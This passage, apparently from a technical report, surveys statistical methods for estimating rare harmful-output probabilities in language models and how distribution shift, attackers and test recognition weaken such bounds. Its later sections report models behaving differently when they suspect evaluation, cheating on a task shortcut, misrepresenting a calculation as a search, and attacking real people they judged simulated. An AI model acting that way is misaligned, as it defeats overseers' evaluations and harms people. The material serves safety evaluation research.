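Forecasts of deployment risk start from elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure by counting. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a tester needs about a million sampled answers for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities or internal activity can often estimate the failure probability with far fewer.

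### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. The tester draws k answers from a different distribution, the proposal, under which harmful answers are more probable. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The estimate of the failure probability is

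(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summing over the k answers.

The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the answer's weight. If the proposal gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1000. As long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true failure probability.

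Suppose the medicines assistant can give only two answers to a question, a safe dose and an overdose, and it gives the overdose with a probability of one in a million. The proposal gives each answer half the time. Of 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal, about 500 will be overdoses, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 3 percent of that value. Plain sampling would need a billion answers for the same precision.

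With only two possible answers, the tester could have read the probability of the overdose directly from the model. Importance sampling becomes useful when an overdose can be worded in millions of ways. The model provides the probability of any one wording, but nobody can list every wording and add up the probabilities.

A poor proposal can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose the overdose has a common wording, with a probability of 9 in a million, and a rare wording, with a probability of 1 in a million. The proposal produces the rare wording half the time but the common one only once in 10 million answers. In 1,000 samples, the tester will almost certainly see only the rare wording, always with the same weight, and estimate about one in a million, a tenth of the true probability. In about one in 10,000 repetitions of the test, the common wording appears with a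 weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to 9 percent. The average over all repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the test once doesn't see that average.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Long answers make the weights even less stable, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each fragment of text. If the probabilities under the original and the proposal differ by 5 percent in the same direction at each of 200 fragments, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

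### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as the model approaches failure and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where reaching L_K is a failure. The failure probability is then

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million. The tester might start with 1,000 random inputs, keep those that reach the first threshold, and copy them until there are 1,000 again. A random procedure then alters each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the threshold. The share of altered copies that reach the next threshold estimates the next factor. If the alterations are thorough enough to make the copies independent, six rounds give the product with a standard error of about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need more than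 18 million inputs to match that standard error.

This works for the assistant only if rising doses lead gradually to overdoses. When an obsolete unit makes the dose jump from an ordinary level to forty times the maximum, there are no intermediate thresholds on the way to the failure. A yes-or-no judge gives no intermediate scores. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the chance that an unfinished answer ends in failure. But before the first word, that chance is the failure probability the tester is trying to estimate.

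### Searching inputs and extrapolating activations

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that don't search for failures. They used three very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words in random order or pieces of Python code ending in a colon. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a fragment of text) as the most probable continuation.

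Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. The chosen token would almost never appear in that many runs of plain sampling.

Their importance sampling methods change the distribution of inputs, because these models always give the same output for the same input. One method treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

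Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The better of two versions records the network's last internal state for each of 65,000 inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which yields 4.3 billion synthetic states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the rare output.

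Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The random walk averaged a loss of roughly 1.5, which corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Extrapolation averaged 1.7 to 2.2, and giving the same well-chosen constant for every token averaged about 2.6. More samples improved extrapolation only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

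Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because searching for inputs can be hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. A search for an input that produces a chosen code will fail, and importance sampling will estimate the probability as zero. Treating the code as random gives the right probability immediately. But that assumption would fail if somebody had altered the model to output the chosen code for one common input.

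They also hope to use the estimates in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures the search found, which developers already do. Lowering an extrapolated estimate might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

A zero estimate makes Wu and Hilton's loss infinite, and the search methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

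They also added a new method that applies multilevel splitting to internal states instead of text. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the states from 65,536 inputs. It then moves a population of 2,000 states towards the region where the model ranks the target token first, using successive thresholds on the target's lead over the highest-ranked other token.

The table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

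| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, adjusted estimates | Roughly equal penalties, unadjusted | Heavier penalty for underestimates, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by random walk | 1.55, 1.65, 1.48 | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Search by separate positions | 1.37, 1.70, 1.92 | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70, 2.09, 2.16 | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
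| Splitting on internal states | not included | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

The loss in the last column is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's, yet the search methods drop from best to worst. The main reason is that the adjustment had replaced their zeros with sensible small numbers. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made recombination look worse.)

The choice between the two remaining methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does better when underestimates are penalized more. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but it sometimes underestimates badly. A developer deciding whether to release a medicines assistant might prefer recombination, while someone with limited time to investigate alarms might prefer splitting, although it takes 300 to 400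 times as long to run.

Some of the measured differences are noise. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the reference estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable references, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties.

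Splitting also depends on the distribution fitted to the internal states. On the hardest set of inputs, it underestimated the probability of 1 of 12 test tokens by a factor of 1,000 or more. With a bell curve in place of the heavy-tailed distribution, it underestimated 11 of the 12 by that much. The method shares this weakness with extreme value theory, because its estimates depend on an assumed tail. Some of the states it reaches may also not correspond to any text that a user could type. Parulekar and Liu present the estimates as diagnostic evidence and state explicitly that they are not a safety certificate.

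### Rare answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers while holding the query fixed. Sampling 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful requests had revealed many failures that didn't appear with one answer per request, but it took more than three million answers per model. To reduce this number, they sample from a proposal, an altered version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers but otherwise stays close to the original. They try different degrees of alteration on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the most stable estimates.

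The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a probability of harmful answers of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from plain sampling would include no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most when these were rare.

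This comparison tests the method only on moderately rare failures. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, and the request-by-request comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in those samples. Some of the method's estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, too low for plain sampling to check.

An indirect check supports the estimates. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 25 rewordings, then sampled 100 ordinary answers to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61 percent of these rewordings, compared with 11 percent of the original requests.

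Estimates for individual queries also lead to a simple forecast for unseen ones. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If new queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For instance, if 1 in 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability above 10 percent, a batch of 5,000 new queries has a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one such query. Angell and colleagues used this formula for their forecasts on held-out rewordings, estimating F from the measured rewordings. With F estimated this way, the formula gives a risk of zero if no measured query exceeds τ, so a forecast for 10 million queries still needs an extrapolation such as the Gumbel-tail method.

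Angell and colleagues need some examples of harmful answers to build and tune the proposal, and a developer may have none for very rare failures. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, using a signal that can guide it before any failure has occurred. A penalty limits how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Each event's probability had been estimated independently, so the test covers much rarer events than 10,000 plain samples could.

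The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at estimating the probability that particular tokens appear when that probability was below one in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 percent of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check a precise limit.

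*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explores whole answers using a random walk that favours high scores. A walk that makes small changes can miss isolated kinds of failure. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a form of splitting to partly written answers. Suppose 1,000 answers are in progress, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the model's internal activity suggests that ten of them may become harmful. The method resamples the ten up to 500 copies and the other 990 down to 500. Each group keeps its total weight, which is 1 percent for the suspicious answers and 99 percent for the rest. The method repeats this at intervals, then adds up the weights of the finished answers that are harmful.

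Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the unfinished answers. A misleading signal therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average. The developer can also reuse the answers after changing the definition of harm. A proposal built for the old definition may miss failures under the new one.

### Lower bounds without matching upper bounds

An unbiased estimate gives some protection against overstating the risk. The estimate is never negative and equals the failure probability on average, so by Markov's inequality it can reach twenty times that probability at most 5 percent of the time. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the failure probability with 95 percent confidence, whatever proposal the tester used. No multiple of the estimate gives an upper bound in the same way. In the example with two wordings, the estimate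 was a tenth of the true probability in 99.99 percent of repetitions, and a worse proposal could have produced a far larger underestimate.

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower bound that doesn't need a confidence level. They fix the prompt and arrange all possible answers in a tree, where each branch adds one fragment of text. Multiplying the model's probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path's text. A search uses the model's internal activity to choose branches that seem likely to become harmful.

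When the judge labels a text harmful, the search adds that text's probability to a running total and stops following the branch, since by definition every continuation is harmful too. The search never counts an answer twice, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. The search can use any rule of thumb to choose branches, because a bad choice only makes the total smaller.

One experiment gave Phi-4 a request about explosives and used a list of forbidden words to judge its answers. With a budget of 1,000 generated fragments, plain sampling found no harmful answer. The search proved that the probability of harm was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The upper limit from the Clopper–Pearson interval was 26 percent, about what a dozen harmless answers would give. For a similar request to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit was 5.2 percent.

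Searching longer can raise the lower bound but lowers the upper bound only slightly. To prove that harm has a probability of at most one in a million, the search would have to find complete harmless answers that together account for 99.9999 percent of the probability. If the most likely fragment has a probability of 90 percent at each of 100 steps, the answer made of those fragments has a probability of only 0.003 percent.

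Importance sampling doesn't remove this difficulty. Probabilities add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some answers more common must make others rarer. If the failures are among the answers made rarer, they are harder to find than with plain sampling. The tester can guard against this by drawing one answer in ten from the original model. If 10,000 answers include no failures, the 1,000 from the original model give an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, ten times the limit from drawing all 10,000 from the original model.

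A lower bound can still be enough to reject the medicines assistant. Suppose a regulator allows one overdose in 10 million answers, and one question makes up 1 in 1,000 queries. If the search proves that this question produces an overdose at least once in 1,000 answers, the assistant's overall failure probability is at least one in a million, ten times the regulator's limit. If the search finds no overdose, the developer still has only the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 from the clean tests.

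## When deployment inputs are not drawn like the test inputs

The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the medicines assistant's failure probability applies only to questions drawn from the test distribution. Questions in deployment may differ because usage drifts, attackers look for weaknesses, or red-teamers chose the test questions. The model may also behave differently on inputs that look like tests. Two rules limit how much a change of distribution can raise the failure probability.

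### The density ratio and the total variation distance

The density ratio of a question is how many times more probable it is in deployment than in testing. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of question x in testing and in deployment, f(x) the chance that the assistant fails on it, and M the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all questions. Since Q(x) is never more than M times P(x),

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ M Σ P(x) f(x).

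The failure probability in deployment is therefore at most M times the failure probability in testing.

Suppose a transplant centre buys the assistant, and 1 in 1,000 test questions came from transplant patients. If the centre's patients ask the same kinds of questions, each question is 1,000 times as common at the centre as in the tests, so M is 1,000. The limit of 0.03 percent becomes 30 percent, or 3 million failures in 10 million queries. This limit is only slightly pessimistic, because only about ten of the 10,000 tests came from transplant patients, and ten tests without a failure give a limit of 26 percent alone.

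The other bounds weaken in the same way. For quantiles, one in 10 million deployment answers may exceed a dose that only one in 10 billion test answers exceeds, so a tail fitted to the test answers has to extend to a probability 1,000 times smaller.

| Result from the assistant's tests | On the test distribution | In a deployment with M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability after no failures | 0.03% | 30% |
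| Failure probability after three failures | 0.078% | 78% |
| Chance of exceeding a dose ceiling with ten fitted numbers | 0.157% | no limit |
| Average chance of exceeding the highest dose in the tests (conformal) | 0.01% | 10% |
| One-in-10-million dose, tail index 0 | 1.28 times the safe maximum | up to 1.63 times |
| One-in-10-million dose, tail index 0.2 | 2.26 times the safe maximum | up to 7.6 times |
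| Forecast of the worst-query risk (Gumbel-tail) | 55% | up to 87% |

The worst case stays the same when the input distribution changes, because its definition doesn't involve a distribution. The lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues proved for one fixed prompt also stay the same.

The second rule uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of questions. The questions on which the assistant fails are one such set, so the failure probability can rise by at most this distance. (The rule also holds when the answers are random.)

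Suppose a new drug comes on the market after the tests, and 1 percent of deployment questions concern it while the rest follow the test distribution. M is infinite, because questions about the drug have zero probability under the test distribution. But the total variation distance is only 1 percentage point, so by the second rule the failure probability is at most 1.03 percent. At the transplant centre, the distance is 99.9 percentage points, so the second rule gives no useful limit. A developer can apply both rules and use the lower result.

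Both M and the total variation distance depend on the deployment, so the developer can't calculate them from the 10,000 tests. With a sample of deployment questions, the developer can estimate a lower bound on the distance. If a classifier flags 40 percent of deployment questions and 10 percent of test questions as coming from deployment, the distance is at least about 30 percentage points. It could be much larger, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

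### An attacker who picks the question

If an attacker always sends the same question, that question has probability 1 in deployment, and its density ratio is 1 divided by its probability in testing. For the question with an obsolete unit and a misspelt drug name, the ratio is 10 billion. M has no upper limit, because the attacker can pick an even rarer question. The total variation distance is almost 1, so neither rule gives a limit.

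The failure probability is then the elicitation probability of the attacker's question. A bound that holds for every possible deployment distribution is therefore equivalent to a worst-case bound.

The bound on failures is lower if attackers send only a small share of the questions. If they send 1 in 1,000 and everyone else's questions follow the test distribution, the total variation distance between the deployment and test distributions is at most 0.1 percentage points. The failure probability is then at most 0.13 percent, or 13,000 failures in 10 million questions. But the attackers choose the kind of failure they cause, and all 10,000 of their questions could produce a fortyfold overdose.

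Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers adapt. Training KataGo against one adversary didn't protect it from the next.

### Usage that drifts

Ordinary usage changes even when no one is trying to break the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much this matters for OpenAI's models. They had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with those after the new model's release.

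To isolate the effect of changing conversations, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own. Misbehaviour rates on the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the real software caused larger errors. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for one misbehaviour, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.

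M could have been much larger than the factor of 2.5, because a rare kind of question could have become 1,000 times as common without changing any of the 20 rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour with that frequency would still occur about 50 times in the assistant's 10 million queries.

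Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much coverage conformal prediction loses when the data drift. The developer gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and uses the weights when ranking the scores. Coverage then falls short of its target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of examples and its distribution after swapping example i with the new example. If the examples are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

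Suppose the developer collected 100 questions a day for 100 days, and the distribution shifted by 0.01 percentage points each day. With equal weights, the average age of a question is about 50 days, so drift can reduce coverage by about 1 percentage point. The chance that the next answer exceeds the highest dose in the tests is then at most about 1.02 percent, compared with 0.01 percent without drift. If the developer instead gives questions from the last ten days a weight of 1 and older ones a weight of 0, drift reduces coverage by at most 0.11 points. Using the highest of the remaining 1,000 scores as the limit gives an average error rate of 0.1 percent before drift, so the total is at most about 0.21 percent. At this rate of drift, ten days is the best window, and collecting more old questions would not help.

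The bound also holds if the distances compare only the scores instead of the full questions. Coverage would not drop if users switched from asking about hay fever to asking about flu, as long as the distribution of the assistant's dose scores stayed the same.

Barber and colleagues tried the method on records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage of the ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 percent target for a long period, while coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. The bound helps only if the developer has reason to believe that the distances for recent data are small.

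### Reweighting for a known shift

A developer who knows how the distribution has changed can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration example by its density ratio. Their method assumes that only the mix of questions has changed, so each question has the same distribution of right answers as before.

For the transplant centre, the weights are 1,000 for questions from transplant patients and 0 for the rest. Reweighting corrects the bias but leaves about ten usable examples out of 10,000. Setting the ceiling at the highest of ten scores gives an average error rate of 1 in 11.

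Reweighting also can't supply evidence about kinds of questions that are missing from the tests. At the clinics where one question in ten uses the obsolete unit, the density ratio is 10,000 for a question with the unit and about 0.9 for any other. The 10,000 tests probably include no question with the unit, so their weights total about 9,000. The method counts the new question as an additional example with an infinite score. If the new question uses the unit, its weight is 10,000 out of about 19,000, or 53 percent, so the method returns an infinite ceiling for any error rate below 53 percent. That ceiling is useless to the patient, but it shows the developer that the tests don't cover this kind of question.

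Barber and colleagues point out that the method needs very accurate density ratios, which are hard to get for complicated inputs such as text. With the wrong ratios, it loses its guarantee even if the distribution hasn't changed.

### Tests that red-teamers select

If the assistant safely answers 10,000 questions from a red team, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the failure probability for ordinary users is at most 0.03 percent, because the questions are not random draws from what users ask. If nobody on the team thinks of the obsolete unit, M is infinite.

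Selected tests can also mislead a developer about whether a new model is better. Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The selected prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, about as often as chance would, while the replayed conversations predicted it in 12. A likely reason is that prompts chosen for an old model's failures mostly measure whether the new model shares those weaknesses.

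Replaying conversations was less useful for forecasting when little had changed between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model gave a better forecast for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

A developer can use a red team and still have a valid bound by drawing some of the tests at random. Suppose 5,000 tests are random draws from the deployment distribution and the red team writes another 5,000. If the random half produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.06 percent. The red team's half may reveal failures too rare to appear in the random half.

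### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

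This figure doesn't show that exchangeability fails. If the model also suspected a test in 96 percent of real conversations, it would not be distinguishing tests from deployment. Even a model that could always tell the difference might behave the same way in both, and then its failures would still be exchangeable and the bounds would hold.

But the figure does mean a developer can't simply assume exchangeability. Suppose the medicines assistant suspected a test in 96 percent of its 10,000 tests and will never suspect one in deployment. Then only about 400 tests show how it behaves without that suspicion. If all 400 were clean, its failure probability in deployment is at most 0.75 percent, or 75,000 failures in 10 million queries. The density-ratio rule gives the same bound, because unsuspecting answers are 25 times as common in deployment as in testing. If the assistant had suspected a test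 every time, there would be no bound. Even the 0.75 percent assumes that those 400 tests otherwise resemble deployment and that the assistant wrote down every suspicion.

Evidence is mixed on how models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so the evaluations understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

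Models can also look safer when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave models an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

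A model can also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. During one of AISI's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

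A developer therefore has to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, as well as how often that suspicion occurs. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

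Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations were tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional tests and 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.93. It classified 5.12 percent of replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same as for real ones.

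The remaining gap of 0.26 points is small but could still matter for a strict certificate, since adding it to the assistant's limit of 0.03 percent gives 0.29 percent. The true distance may be larger, because GPT-5.2 may have missed some differences. If the model under test recognised something like the clinics' secret code, a tester without the code could not reproduce the conditions of deployment.

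### Peer pressure

A model's answers to the same questions can change when its input includes other text. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studied this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions alone, and Hu and Su used its probabilities to calibrate prediction sets with 90 percent coverage. They then gave each model the same questions together with an invented discussion in which several other models gave the same wrong answer.

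Coverage fell to 73.9 percent. In one run, the discussion removed the right answer from the prediction set for 19.8 percent of questions and added it for 3.2 percent. When the invented peers disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94 percent.

The damage was worse for questions on which the models had been barely confident enough for the right answer to be included. For a system that averaged the four models, coverage of these questions fell from 87.3 to 47.4 percent. Hu and Su also simulated an attacker who, without needing to know the right answers, targeted the tenth of questions on which the system's reported confidence was lowest. Coverage of those questions fell from 92.2 to 51.9 percent, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1 to 86.0 percent, so a developer who monitored only the overall figure could easily miss the attack.

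Reweighting has no effect here because the questions have the same distribution as before, so every density ratio is 1. The developer could count the discussion as part of the input, but the attacker writes the discussion and can change it in response to any estimate of the ratios.

Recalibrating on questions that came with a misleading discussion brought overall coverage back to 90 percent and coverage of the vulnerable questions to 83.9 percent. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. In one proposed safety system, the model acts by itself only when its prediction set contains a single answer, and otherwise refers the question to a person. After recalibration, it would do so on 3.6 percent of questions, compared with 44.6 percent under the original calibration when there was no misleading discussion.

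With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-9B kept its 90 percent coverage, but Qwen-7B fell to 61 percent, and even a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 63 percent. Hu and Su suggest measuring how often each model abandons a right answer under pressure, because this rate predicted fairly well which models would lose the most coverage. A developer could run the same check on the medicines assistant by adding invented forum posts that all recommend the same wrong dose.

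### Calibrating on attacked inputs

If attackers will alter the inputs, the developer can alter the calibration examples too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) analyses this for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can change slightly. If the developer's attack has the same form and strength as the real one, the scores are exchangeable again and the usual guarantee holds.

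The developer usually doesn't know how strong the real attack will be. Qian and Xing show that a stronger calibration attack leads to larger prediction sets and higher coverage. They also consider a tolerance band, such as coverage between 87 and 93 percent for a target of 90 percent. A given calibration strength keeps coverage within the band for a range of real attack strengths. Choosing a stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without making it wider. Its width is approximately

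β / (s × g),

where β is the tolerance (3 percentage points in this example), s is how quickly the model's probability for the right answer changes with the input, and g is the density of calibration scores near the threshold. If the model is twice as sensitive, the range is half as wide.

The analysis assumes a smooth model and small changes to the input, so it suits slight changes to the pixels of a photograph better than a reworded question, which can differ completely from the original text. It also assumes that the real attack works the same way as the calibration attack.

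*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a model against one type of attack under every listed combination of settings, such as the number and size of steps. For each combination, it attacks a random sample of inputs and counts how often a right answer becomes wrong. A statistical test then gives a p-value, which is small if a model with a failure probability above α would be unlikely to fail so few times. PROSAC certifies the model only if the largest of these p-values is at most ζ.

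Suppose the developer runs an automatic rewording attack on the 10,000 questions with 100 different settings, and the assistant never recommends an overdose. The limit of 0.03 percent then holds for all 100 settings at once, still with 95 percent confidence, because the assistant has to pass with every setting. If its failure probability is above the limit for even one setting, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing with that one, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing with all of them. The confidence was lower when the developer tested five versions of the assistant and released the first that passed, because each version added another chance of a false certificate.

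To save computation, PROSAC searches for the most damaging settings instead of trying every combination. In experiments with image classifiers, larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones.

PROSAC's certificate covers only the attack that the developer ran, with a fixed limit on how much it may change the input. Feng and colleagues note that no certificate could cover an attacker who can change the input by any amount. A better attack within the same limit could also succeed where the tested one failed, as Goodfellow's staircase example showed for attacks that follow slopes. By contrast, smoothing a model's output with random noise can protect against every sufficiently small change. PROSAC also assumes that the attacker starts from inputs drawn at random from the test distribution, but a real attacker can start from the input that is easiest to exploit.

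### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the questions arise. It adjusts the threshold during deployment, an approach that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. In a simple version, the developer raises the dose ceiling after every answer that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after every other answer:

new ceiling = old ceiling + γ(e − α),

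where e is 1 if the answer exceeded the ceiling and 0 if not, α is the target error rate, and γ controls the size of the steps.

Suppose α is 1 in 10,000, γ is 1, and the software prevents any dose above 40 times the safe maximum. The ceiling, measured in multiples of the safe maximum, rises by 0.9999 after each answer that exceeds it and falls by 0.0001 after each one that doesn't. The total change in the ceiling therefore equals the number of answers that exceeded it minus α times the number of queries. The ceiling can never pass 41, because it rises only when an answer exceeds it and no answer can exceed 40. So in 10 million queries, at most 1,041 answers can exceed the ceiling. This holds for any sequence of queries, including one from an attacker who watches the ceiling move.

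However, the guarantee only limits how often answers exceed the ceiling, and the ceiling may rise until it is useless. An attacker who keeps sending the question that produces a fortyfold overdose will push the ceiling above 40 after about 40 attempts. After that, only about one in 10,000 of these overdoses exceeds the ceiling, and the rest count as successes.

Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For exchangeable data, a method can produce intervals no longer than the best fixed interval while missing only slightly more often than the target. For arbitrary data, if the intervals may be at most μ times as long as the best fixed one, some sequence forces the method to miss more often than the target by a factor of roughly

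log(1/w) / log μ,

where w is the shortest interval length that matters, as a share of the whole range. With a w of 1/1,000 and a μ of 5, this is about 4, apart from a constant. Srinivas also proves that no single method can achieve the best result for both kinds of data.

On arbitrary data, a method can give a guarantee for the next answer alone only if it returns essentially the whole range of answers. Online methods therefore guarantee only an average over time, in which every miss counts the same. If someone finds the wording that produces a fortyfold overdose and a patient uses it once, the overdose counts as one of the 1,041 misses the guarantee allows, and the method raises its ceiling only after the patient has received the answer.

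## Assumptions about the model that turn samples into worst-case bounds

To get a worst-case bound from samples, the developer needs a proven limit on how much the system's behaviour can differ between a tested input and nearby untested inputs.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

Suppose the developer of the medicines assistant moves the arithmetic into a separate dose calculator. This is a small neural network that receives two numbers, the patient's weight and kidney function, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its output is the dose as a multiple of the safe maximum. The calculator has a Lipschitz constant L if the outputs for two patients never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. If every permitted input lies within a distance r of a tested one, then

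worst value ≤ highest tested value + L × r.

The value at an untested input can exceed the value at its nearest tested neighbour by at most L × r, so no input's value can exceed the highest tested value by more than L × r.

The developer can place 10,000 tests on a grid of 100 by 100, so that no patient is more than 0.0071 away from a test. If the highest tested dose is 92 percent of the safe maximum and L is 5, no patient can get more than 96 percent. This bound holds even for a patient whom an attacker invents, and it needs no confidence level because the developer chose the test points instead of drawing them at random. The assumption about L rules out anything like the copied assistant with one hidden overdose, because the output would have to change at a rate of more than 5,000 to reach forty times the safe maximum between two grid points.

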